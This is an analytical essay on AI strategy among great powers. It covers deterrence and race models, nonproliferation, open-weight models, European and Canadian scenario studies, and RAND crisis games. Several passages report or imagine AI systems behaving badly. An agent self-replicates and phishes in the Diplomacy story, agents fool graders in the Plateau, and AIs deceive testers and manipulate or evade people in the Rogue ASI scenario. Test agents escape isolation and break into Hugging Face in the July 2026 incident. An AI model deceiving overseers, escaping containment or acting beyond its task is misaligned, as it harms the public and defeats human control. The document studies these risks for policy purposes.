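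If Fearon is right, the great powers have much less reason to sabotage each other's AI, because they can survive losing the race. He thinks the main threat to national security is that AGI could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn societies against themselves. That would make nonproliferation the more important part of the strategy. But his argument applies only to countries with a secure nuclear arsenal, and even there the arsenal doesn't protect people from their own government.

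Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. A government might still start a war because it wrongly thought its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it. So Fearon's argument would help keep the peace only if officials in Washington and Beijing believed it.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, points to another difference by separating the decision to build nuclear weapons from the decision to use them. In its example, building costs a country 1 and lets it take 2 from an opponent that hasn't built any. Each country therefore does better by building, gaining 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't build and losing 1 instead of 2 if it does. Under MAD, however, each country does best by not using its weapons as long as it expects the same restraint from the other. MAD discouraged states from using weapons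 they already had, whereas MAIM has to stop them from building something, and in this example the incentive to build is much stronger than the incentive to use.

The threat of sabotage could even make a country launch its AI sooner, before a rival can act. Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that rivals already have a reason to hurry. The first country to build AGI would gain so much that each has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other can. The article calls this the "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other side's success more.

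Other RAND researchers propose relying less on threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller would make the AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare countermeasures against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A country that could withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres. But resilience takes years to build and might not be enough against an opponent with superintelligence.

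### The race as a game

Root models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the simplest version, each country chooses once between cooperation and sabotage. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage, while a country that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 1. Sabotage then yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperative rival and 2 instead of 1 against a hostile one, so both countries choose it and get 2 each.

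This is a prisoner's dilemma, a worse result than Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for. They want the threat of sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance without any actual sabotage. That works only if a country believes its rival will leave it alone when it shows restraint, but in Root's simplest game the rival attacks anyway.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a post on LessWrong, claims that MAIM has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side could improve on by changing its own. It also warns that uncertainty about MAIM makes miscalculation more likely. Root's game does have a Nash equilibrium, in which both countries sabotage each other. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the model, and each makes the competition more intense.

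Root finds that the shared dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could change this by giving both countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly backed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while continuing their own arms race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a different model to show how large the shared risk has to be. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development, and one of them builds AGI first. The first gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one-half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict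 between great powers.

Accelerating against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), minus the cost *c*. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, for example, the gain before the cost is 20. The table shows the countries' expected payoffs for one shared cost below 20 and one above it.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both are careful** | 60 each | 60 each |
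| **One accelerates** | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
| **Both accelerate** | 50 each | 30 each |

With a shared loss of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 instead of 60. With a shared loss of 30, a country does better by being careful if its rival is careful. But if the rival accelerates, both countries lose the 30 anyway and the careful one also falls behind, getting 10 when it could have had 30 by accelerating. Mutual care and mutual acceleration are both stable, so two governments could stay in the Lowy Institute's "suicide region" even though each knew the danger.

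The choice now depends on how much each country trusts its rival. In this example, a country should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If the shared cost were 100, a chance above one-fifth would be enough. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that the two countries need a common understanding of the risks and some way to check each other's behaviour.

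Misuse gives the countries a reason to cooperate in this model because they can avoid the damage by being careful. If criminals would get the technology within a few years however carefully the two governments developed it, the damage would lower every payoff in the table by the same amount, and neither country would have a new reason to slow down. A government that wants the threat of misuse to bring rivals together has to show that restraint would reduce misuse.

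Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds until one of them builds AGI. With a shared cost of 10, the net gain from accelerating against a careful rival is 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, cooperation is stable as long as careful development earns at least about 1.1 more per round than acceleration. At 50 per cent, it has to earn 10 more. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far away. When AGI is close, a country has less to lose by breaking the agreement, because AGI may arrive before its rival can respond.

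The model treats the two countries as identical and assumes they agree about the risks. If one government puts the shared cost at 10 and the other puts it at 30, the first will accelerate, and then the second will too. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that coming second might be better than coming first, if the follower can learn from the leader's work. In that case, China's emphasis on spreading AI through its industries would make more sense, and so would a less frantic race.

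### Whether nonproliferation can last

Chip controls, weight security and model safeguards guard against different ways a rogue user could get dangerous AI. Chip controls make it harder to train a powerful model or run one at large scale. Weight security stops people from stealing a finished model. Safeguards restrict what customers can do with a model that stays on the developer's servers. Each measure has gaps that the others don't fill. A smuggler with enough chips can train a model instead of stealing one, and someone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

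Falling costs weaken all of this. Suppose a dangerous model costs 1 billion dollars to train today, and the cost falls by two thirds every year. That is roughly what happens if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, even without cheaper chips. If governments can detect any training run that costs more than 10 million dollars, they can control that capability for a little over four years. If they can detect runs above 1 million dollars, they gain only about two more years.

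Nuclear controls have lasted longer partly because the physics doesn't change, whereas each better algorithm reduces the number of chips needed for a given capability. Smaller projects would also weaken deterrence, because rivals couldn't easily find one that fits in an ordinary data centre.

Even after training became cheap, a government could run far more copies of a model than a gang could. This advantage would help against cyberattacks but might not stop a pathogen, since a single copy could be enough to help design one. Nonproliferation is therefore mostly a way to gain time, and its value depends on whether society uses that time to strengthen its defences.

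International agreements could extend the delay, but someone has to check that countries keep them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this is so hard for AI. Nuclear facilities have a narrow purpose and are fairly easy to observe, while military and civilian AI often use the same systems. To tell military from civilian uses, inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel", which would require military systems to be visibly different from civilian ones, for example by using watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid losing access to rich markets.

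Such a cartel might help governments verify each other's promises, but its members would have power over everyone outside it. They could, in the name of safety, set standards that only they could afford to meet.

Nonproliferation can also make domination easier. A government can use a chip register to find smuggled chips, but also to locate its critics' computers. If developers let fewer employees access a model's weights, thieves have fewer people to bribe, but fewer people would notice if someone gave the model a hidden loyalty. If only approved customers can use the strongest models, whoever approves them can favour allies. Under these conditions, a small group could use AI to take over a state. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on foreign rivals to prevent domination, but they are poorly placed to protect a country's citizens from their own leaders.

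A state that pursues competitiveness without limit adds to the danger of concentration. Domestic chip factories would make the United States less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan. But China can't know whether a new factory is insurance or part of a bid to dominate, and may respond by speeding up its own programme. The risk is smaller if a country invests mainly in things that protect it, such as secure power grids, than if it also tries to widen its lead in AI. Under MAIM, rivals are supposed to sabotage such attempts.

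### Open models as a check on power

There is a strong case for open-weight models as a safeguard against domination by one actor. A company can't withdraw a model that people already run on their own machines, or raise its price once they depend on it. A smaller country can adapt one without permission from Washington or Beijing. Journalists, courts and opposition parties can use it to examine what a government is doing. Researchers can test the model directly, though they may still miss a hidden loyalty.

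The check works only if open models stay close to the best private ones. At today's pace, a model six months behind may be good enough for most of these purposes. But if AI greatly sped up research inside one company, the same gap would equal years of ordinary progress. Publishing last year's model wouldn't help citizens much against a government with that company's latest system. Citizens would also need enough chips to run the open model well, and chip controls could keep them from getting those chips.

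However, as AI improves, each new open model could help a rogue user more, even if it falls further behind private systems. Open publication is therefore easiest to justify now, for models that offer little help with mass-casualty weapons, and will become harder to justify as models improve. A blanket ban would remove a useful check on power, and most of the models it covered couldn't cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

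Governments could instead test each model for specific dangers, such as help with pathogens, and restrict publication only if the model increases users' ability to cause harm by more than a set amount. The developer would then give independent researchers, courts and legislatures access to the restricted model on its servers, without handing over weights that a thief could copy. Ordinary citizens would still depend on these groups, and an executive branch that controlled the servers could cut off the groups' access.

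A restriction is easier to reverse than publication, but officials might keep renewing it for their own benefit. A law could make the restriction expire after a year unless evaluators independent of both the government and the developer found that the model would still give attackers substantial help that defences couldn't yet counter.

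## European scenarios and the outcomes that the pair leaves out

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a plan to prevent domination and disorder, so it is enough only if advanced AI can't go badly wrong in other ways. Scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, help test this because their designers didn't start from those two disasters. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) describe five scenarios that begin in 2025, each with two endings. Several of the ten endings are neither domination nor disorder.

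### How nine questions became five scenarios

The team used morphological analysis. They began with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered for policy and didn't simply follow from one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question:

- Can AI agents reliably do routine office tasks that take more than five steps?
- Can AI make AI research at least three times as fast?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
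- Does anyone know how to keep an AI system's goals in line with its developer's once people can no longer judge its work?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
- Is any developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Can anyone download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ calculations?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive strategic advantage?
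- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, agreed to binding limits on the most dangerous models?

Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team removed those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They then revised the stories with help from about 20 experts, none from AI companies. They considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it.

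Among other combinations, the team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. Ruling out this pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter. The Centre for Future Generations explains that such futures aren't unlikely, but that misuse gives policymakers more to prepare for. That is a fair reason for a planning exercise, but it means that nobody can cite the scenarios as evidence that open models lead to disorder, since the team had already excluded the alternative.

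The centre's account of this step also mistakenly lists the excluded pair as open models with inadequate safeguards, which describes misuse rather than its absence. The question about safeguards covers only closed models and biological design tools anyway, so neither answer shows whether people misuse an open model.

The team also ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't treat AI as a security emergency without it. But governments act on what they expect, so two of them could race for years towards automated research that never arrived.

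### Five stories with two endings each

In the Plateau, developers run out of good training data, agents learn to fool the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. In the ending A Bright Winter, one last enormous training run disappoints and AI shares collapse, but cheap models that run on a phone keep improving daily life. In Decentralised Mayhem, that training run succeeds. Four months later, another company publishes the weights of an equally capable agent, with built-in protection against retraining it for crime. By December 2027, a research collective has broken the protection, and ransomware cripples shops, delivery networks and town halls.

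In Big AI, agents do valuable work under supervision, but only companies with vast computing power can build them. Three American companies end up with about 85 per cent of the world market. In The Agent Economy, AI does 40 per cent of America's cognitive work by 2029, profits rise sharply and many graduates lose their jobs. In Silicon Blackmail, the three companies threaten to leave the European Union if it tightens its data rules. The EU gives way, and the companies then use the same threat against American states.

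In Diplomacy, a user tells Nova, an agent from the fictional company FrontierAI, to make money fast. Nova copies itself to rented servers and collects about 140,000 dollars, mostly by phishing and emptying cryptocurrency wallets, before the company shuts it down. The accident frightens governments into cooperating. In Licensed Utopia, researchers find a way to detect deception in AI systems, and a treaty allows licensed companies to build stronger models under inspection. The companies pay a 25 per cent tax, which the treaty's members share. In Unstable Pause, safety research falls behind. The United States and China have agreed not to release stronger models, but each starts using them in secure government facilities because it fears what the other will gain.

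In Arms Race, the United States and China each merge their companies' work into state projects, and China steals American models. Chinese leaders come to fear that the United States will soon be able to stop nuclear missiles, so they propose a pause. Washington refuses because nobody could verify it. In Hot War, China invades Taiwan, automated systems retaliate within seconds, and each side attacks the other's data centres. In Multipolar World, China blockades Taiwan instead, and a nuclear standoff ends in a truce with international monitors. The EU argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand, builds advanced AI of its own and becomes a third power.

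In Take-off, AI systems run AI research by 2028. The best American system stays on its developer's servers, but a Chinese company publishes the weights of two superintelligent models. Terrorists use one to help design a virus, which they release at an airport. By 2030 people still hold the top jobs but mostly approve what the AI recommends. In The Cognitive Revolution, the systems look after people fairly well, who live comfortably but have little say. In Loss of Control, drones kill dozens of political and business leaders within a day. The AI systems behind the attack have conflicting goals, so they design a joint successor, Descendent, to pursue a compromise.

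### Where the endings fall

| Ending | Who holds power | Place between concentrated and diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **A Bright Winter** | Many companies and users | Diffuse, but orderly |
| **Decentralised Mayhem** | Many users, including criminals | Closest to the diffuse outcome |
| **The Agent Economy** | Three companies, under a working government | Fairly concentrated |
| **Silicon Blackmail** | Three companies that can face down governments | Closest to the concentrated outcome |
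| **Licensed Utopia** | Treaty members and a few licensed companies | In the middle |
| **Unstable Pause** | Two governments | Fairly concentrated |
| **Hot War** | Two governments at war | Doesn't fit |
| **Multipolar World** | Three blocs | In the middle |
| **The Cognitive Revolution** | AI systems that mostly help people | Doesn't fit |
| **Loss of Control** | AI systems, then their successor | Doesn't fit |

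Only Silicon Blackmail and Decentralised Mayhem come close to the two disasters, and neither is severe enough to meet the definitions. In Silicon Blackmail, elections continue and the opposition can still speak. The companies' threat to leave also depends on all of them being willing to carry it out. If each had a third of the European market and two left, the one that stayed could triple its sales. The scenario describes a prisoner's dilemma among American states but misses the one among the companies.

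In Decentralised Mayhem, the damage runs to billions of dollars, but governments recover by moving towards centralised control. The United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models, and small businesses have to buy protection from the companies that sell closed ones. Raskin's fear that chaos leads to control partly comes true in this scenario, though a story can only show how that might happen.

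Hot War doesn't fit the pair because two organised states do the damage and neither dominates. Fear of domination still causes the war, since China attacks to avoid falling permanently behind. The two endings of Take-off don't fit because the pair covers a range from a few people holding power to a great many, and in these endings no person really holds it.

The team chose the stories for their variety, so the table shouldn't be read as a set of odds. None of the ten endings has a single ruler or country dominating the world with obedient AI, but that isn't evidence that it won't happen. The team may have left this ending out because they treated a decisive strategic advantage as something that would probably follow from superintelligence, and so didn't make it one of the nine questions.

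The study is also less independent of the others than it looks, and where they agree, it is partly because the same people talked to each other. Its experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as well as Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, and Justin Bullock. Descendent plays much the same part as Consensus-1 in *AI 2027*.

### Capabilities could level off

If AI stops improving, the leader's rivals can catch up before it dominates them. This happens in AI Stall, one of five scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. In that scenario, AI in 2030 is barely better than in 2026, companies in most countries have reached the same level, and anyone with a phone can afford AI of that quality.

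A halt does less to prevent disorder. In the same scenario, attackers take up AI faster than defenders do, and autonomous weapons become cheap. One participant in the workshop behind the report predicted that adoption alone would "entirely change the national security landscape". The danger depends largely on where progress stops. If it stops before AI can give an amateur real help with a pathogen, most of the remaining danger comes from hackers. If it stops just after that point, every developer in the world can catch up to a dangerous level and has more time to do so.

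No one could be sure that a halt in progress was permanent, either. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat a plateau and continued fast progress as nearly interchangeable for planning, because a single breakthrough could end the plateau. They also call a plateau highly unrealistic given recent trends. Decentralised Mayhem starts with such a breakthrough. In the scenario by Özcan and colleagues, progress flattens by late 2026, but this hasn't happened.

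But AI could keep improving without upsetting the balance of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' opinions into three groups. Those who hold the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over some or nearly all of the work people do now. They don't expect it to produce a weapon that lets one country defeat all the others, or to end human civilisation. Some are optimistic, while others fear mass manipulation and extreme concentration of wealth. The Agent Economy is close to what they expect.

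### AI systems could take control

According to Amadori and colleagues, the other two groups, holders of the "dominance doctrine" and the "extinction doctrine", both think superintelligence may come soon and would be powerful enough to overwhelm any opposition. They disagree about whether its owners could control it. If they can, whoever builds it first may rule everyone else, but otherwise the AI may rule its owners too.

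The more likely one of these outcomes is, therefore, the less likely the other can be. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence within some period, and a 25 per cent chance that its builders could control it. Then the chance that someone uses it to dominate the world is at most 15 per cent, while the chance of losing control could be as high as 45 per cent. (People could still seize a country with weaker AI.) Someone who worries mainly about an American or Chinese hegemon is optimistically assuming, often without noticing, that the builders could control superintelligence.

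Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that assumption is probably wrong. They consider human control of superintelligence highly unlikely if it arrives within a few years, and include controllable versions in their scenarios only because some companies and policymakers hope for them. They point out that researchers have already caught AI systems deceiving their testers. A system that did this well enough would pass its tests and be given more responsibility.

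In Cass-Beggs and da Mota's Rogue ASI scenario (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), the AI at first needs people to build and run things for it, so it pays, threatens or persuades them. It may invent medicines to win their trust. Once its robot factories can build more robot factories, it no longer needs anyone. *AI 2027*'s race ending follows a similar course. Cass-Beggs and da Mota add that the number of such systems would make little difference, because a fight between them would be unlikely to put people back in charge. Loss of control therefore doesn't fit on a scale that runs from few holders to many.

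The period of dependence is also the best reason not to despair, because while the AI still needs people, they can cut off its data centre or, as a last resort, shut down large parts of the internet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to prepare for both but consider prevention much safer, because the AI would try to avoid detection and persuade people not to act.

People can also lose control without any AI rebelling. Each company that hands decisions to its AI systems may get what it asked for and beat slower competitors. If all companies do this, people may end up with no important role in the economy or politics, even though each system obeyed its user. The Cognitive Revolution describes a comfortable version of this outcome. Better methods for making AI obey wouldn't prevent this loss of control, and might speed it up, because people delegate more to systems they trust.

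In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its *Brief independent investigation* that August, METR found that hundreds of agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The break-in did not involve a state seeking dominance or a criminal who had obtained the model.

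The opposing view is that such incidents are ordinary security failures. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, and they exploited a flaw in the system meant to isolate them. On this view, talk of AI "escaping" only obscures whose mistake it was, and the remedy is better isolation and closer monitoring, as for any dangerous software.

The sceptics are right to call for better isolation, and the incident was far from a loss of control in the sense used here, since OpenAI could still contain the agents. But weak isolation doesn't explain why hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that nobody had ordered. According to its own report, OpenAI discovered that the agents were probably responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If better isolation stops such attacks, the sceptics will have been right, but it will be harder to call each case a lapse if stronger agents keep getting round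 stronger barriers. Neither a threat of sabotage from China nor better protection against thieves would have prevented this attack.

### Power could stay spread out without disorder

The remaining possibility is that many people have powerful AI and nothing terrible follows. A Bright Winter ends this way, but biological models in that story still can't simulate how particular mutations would affect a virus, so no one has to defend against an AI-designed plague. The story therefore doesn't address the harder question of whether order could survive if widely available systems were truly dangerous.

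*AI Pathways*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, describes such a future in its decentralised defensive pathway. This pathway fills the corner of the grid where there are many holders and defences are strong. It is also among the combinations, out of 512, that the European study's team set aside.

The study still seems to treat the outcome as possible. *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition of the scenarios, lists as a main lesson that open-weight models prevent power from concentrating but need strong defences against misuse. In Take-off, the most dangerous of the five worlds, the defences barely hold. Intelligence agencies with their own superintelligent AI notice suspicious signals, the authorities cancel flights, and a lockdown stops the virus after a few deaths. Governments then monitor waste water,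 install ultraviolet disinfection in public buildings and speed up vaccine development.

Still, the agencies in that story are lucky. The terrorists find a laboratory that makes DNA without screening the order, and officials stop the flights just in time. A society that relies on its defences needs them in place before an attack, but many of those in Take-off come afterwards. AI-powered cyber defence in the story also remains too expensive for many regions. When defence is sold commercially, people with equally good AI can have very unequal protection, so such a society would also have to help poorer places pay for it.

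Dispersed power is much less attractive in Multipolar World, where three blocs hold one another in check. Their governments have power, but it doesn't extend to their citizens. The powerful systems stay secret, governments restrict commercial AI so heavily that markets crash, and people live with the constant threat of war.

### Six dangers from a Canadian workshop

The CIGI report grew out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. CIGI held it with the Privy Council Office, which advises Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry.

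Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their scenarios from the pace of progress (five values), whether people can control the AI (two) and the number of leading developers (three), which gives 30 combinations. They chose five, favouring the extreme ones because governments neglect them. Their summary lists six dangers, including rogue actors and global tyranny. The domination and disorder scenarios leave out the other four or cover them only in part.

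| Danger | Closest European ending | Relation to the pair |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacks by rogue actors** | Decentralised Mayhem | The diffuse outcome, if no authority can contain the attacks |
| **Decline of nations that adopt AI too slowly** | Silicon Blackmail, for Europe | Makes domination by others easier |
| **AI displacing people from decisions through excessive adoption** | The Cognitive Revolution | Outside it |
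| **War between AI powers** | Hot War | Outside it, though fear of domination can start the war |
| **Global tyranny** | None | The concentrated outcome |
| **Loss of control to a rogue superintelligence** | Loss of Control | Outside it |

The list is better evidence of what officials were willing to discuss than of 30 people independently arriving at the same dangers. They had already read a background paper containing the scenarios, and the summary was written by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who were also among the European study's experts. But in the spring of 2025, a body at the centre of a Western government did help to run a workshop where two of the scenarios were world tyranny and human extinction.

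The dangers also affect one another. In the discussion of a single superintelligence under American control, several participants named nuclear confrontation as the main risk, because an adversary might strike before the gap grew too wide. Some thought a country could provoke an attack merely by seeming to have superintelligence, because beliefs would matter more than facts. A country might also pretend to destroy its system and keep using it in secret.

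Cass-Beggs and da Mota propose guarding against tyranny by putting the strongest AI under an organisation whose members include rival military powers. They argue that constitutional checks may fail if one faction has both the AI and the army, whereas rival powers could threaten to retaliate against any member that tried to take over. This deterrent would work only as long as their forces could survive an attack planned by the AI. Members would therefore need to agree in advance on what the AI may not do, such as research into disarming one of them.

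Adopting AI too slowly and adopting it too widely are also opposite dangers. A country that uses too little AI loses wealth and military strength, while one that uses too much becomes dependent on systems it doesn't understand. One country may not be able to take a middle course alone, because its competitors may not do the same. For this reason, the advice for different scenarios conflicts. If AI stalls, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to remove regulations that slow adoption. If it approaches human level, they suggest international limits on how much of society to automate. They recommend starting on both kinds of policy now, and partly reconcile them by favouring reliable tools for general use and keeping unreliable ones out of critical systems. A government could follow that rule without knowing which scenario it was in, provided it could tell a reliable system from one that only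 behaved well in tests.

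## Crisis games and what they have changed

At the Ottawa workshop, officials discussed scenarios that other people had written. Players in a tabletop exercise have to decide what to do next, often before they know what is happening. RAND, whose researchers wrote the eight futures for AGI, runs a long series of these exercises under the name Infinite Potential. In two other games, Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures Project's exercise, the players' decisions shape a race to build the strongest AI.

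### One session from briefing to report

RAND calls its exercises "Day After" games, after a method its researchers developed earlier for other crises. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that because the effects of AGI could be enormous but nobody can say what form they will take, the US government is unlikely to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. Smith and colleagues expect policy to come out of particular crises, and they want officials to know beforehand what they would need in one. If they are right, the people who happen to be handling a crisis will have a lot of influence. The committee that ends up running the world in AI 2027 also forms in an emergency.

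In the Robot Insurgency scenario, ten to sixteen people, without preparing beforehand, play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The game is set in the near future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

An expert tells the players that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and that 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, agree on what they want to achieve, and then debate options including military action against a suspected state and a shutdown of digital systems.

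The second turn is set a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through networks worldwide and started taking over factories, and they don't communicate. The players advise the president again, and the facilitator asks them what they now think of their first recommendations. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to discuss what could have prevented it.

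A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later compare the notes from several runs. They pick out the judgements that the players' advice depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", the players thought someone should have written. These findings make up most of the after-action report.

The researchers write both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn cannot prevent what happens in the second. The game can therefore show what people in these jobs would ask for, but not whether it would work.

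Fifty people played in the four sessions, which began in spring 2025. Seventeen were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the twelve players in the third session were junior analysts, while all eleven in the fourth were officials. Smith and colleagues chose people for their experience and knowledge, and found some through other invitees' recommendations. The players are therefore not a random sample of officials, still less of the public.

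### The 2025 and 2026 series

In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports "hundreds" of simulations.

The published reports cover only some of the games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a race with China to build AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a biological threat. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, China exploits Americans' anger about AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* is about lost jobs and powerful companies. Another RAND report combines five scenarios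 in which public trust, the economy or technical control might collapse.

| Report | Games | Dates | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot Insurgency** | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | An attack by uncontrolled AI agents |
| **Two Moonshots** | 6 | Published October 2025 | A Chinese crash programme, then an American company's claim to have AGI |
| **Viral Uplift** | 10, with 119 players | Published April 2026 | Biological threats made with AI |
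| **Five-scenario report** | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control |
| **Societal Warfare** | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | A Chinese influence campaign that ends in physical attacks |
| **Economic and societal report** | 26, with 10 to 16 players each | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |

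The two reports that each cover 26 games may not describe 52 different games, because both include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap.

All the games in the five-scenario report start from a future in which AGI advances faster than governments can respond. When players in such a game conclude that government is too slow, they are partly repeating what the designers told them. Their more specific complaints are better evidence, because the designers didn't write those into the scenario.

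### Companies that rival governments

The economic and societal games come closest to the concentrated outcome. The players included former officials, business and civil-society leaders, and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia. According to RAND, they repeatedly worried that a few companies with transformative AI could resist oversight, gain control of the political process and concentrate enough wealth to destabilize democracy.

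In nearly every game, players also warned that AGI could eliminate jobs faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond. Income tax revenue would then fall just as more people needed help. The two problems reinforce each other, since a government short of money depends more on well-funded companies.

RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate the most advanced systems themselves instead of relying on what the developers report. It also wants them to write plans for dealing with dominant AI companies, covering everything from sharing information to emergency intervention. These plans would give governments more power over the companies but leave open who would restrain a government that had intervened.

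An internal AI tool synthesised the findings from these 26 games, and people then checked the results. That is a reasonable way to handle so many notes, but a summary of common themes can easily omit a good objection that only one player raised. A count of how many games each concern came up in would make "repeatedly" easier to judge.

Two Moonshots is about domination by a state. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that China's leaders have decided to spend 200 billion dollars on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support. The company has an interest in making this claim, and the players wanted a way to check it.

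The players' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who expected one wanted an aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players often favoured investing in the industry and relaxing energy regulations, and some suggested giving AI companies access to secret government data. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

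Everyone in a session heard the same briefings, so the disagreement probably came from what players already believed about AGI. The more they feared Chinese domination, the more willing they were to speed up American AI, even if that made relations between the two countries somewhat less stable. Speeding it up could give one company and its government a great deal of power together, as in RAND's The New '90s.

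The players in these committee games advise the president, and none of them is assigned to represent Congress, the courts or the opposition. Such a group is well placed to notice a foreign bid for dominance but could easily miss that its own emergency measures are concentrating power at home.

### Dispersed attackers and slow attribution

In Robot Insurgency, the players first had to work out who had attacked them. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to block a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

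The United States could hardly do all of this at once. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is responsible, a 20 per cent chance that terrorists are, and a 30 per cent chance that a rogue AI is. China is the most likely culprit, but if the committee prepared to fight China, there would be an even chance that it was alienating a country whose help it needed.

Some players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They found it hard to be more specific because they didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down some without shutting down all of them. Many of the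 machines belong to private companies or come from abroad.

OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, although it had their records. A government trying to identify a foreign company's agents would have much less evidence.

Several players wanted shutdown switches in networked products, perhaps built into the hardware so that an attacker couldn't override them. In two exercises, discussing these switches raised concerns about security and civil rights. Whoever controlled the switches could stop a dangerous delivery robot, but could also disable a newspaper's vans or an opposition party's computers. Someone who stole access to a switch could also use it as a weapon.

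Societal Warfare posed a different attribution problem. In the game, China first spreads disinformation that exploits Americans' fears about AI safety and losing their jobs to AI, and later physically attacks AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, law students and academics, struggled to tell protest from foreign influence in time to respond. They thought the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. RAND also reports that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

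A state runs the campaign in this scenario, so it isn't an example of the diffuse outcome, even though many of the people involved are ordinary citizens. But the scenario suggests how governments could accidentally make the concentrated outcome more likely. Officials who can't tell a foreign operation from a genuine protest may treat the protesters as foreign agents. RAND's recommendations include retraining for workers and credible safety commitments from AI companies, which would address some of the protesters' grievances without spying on them.

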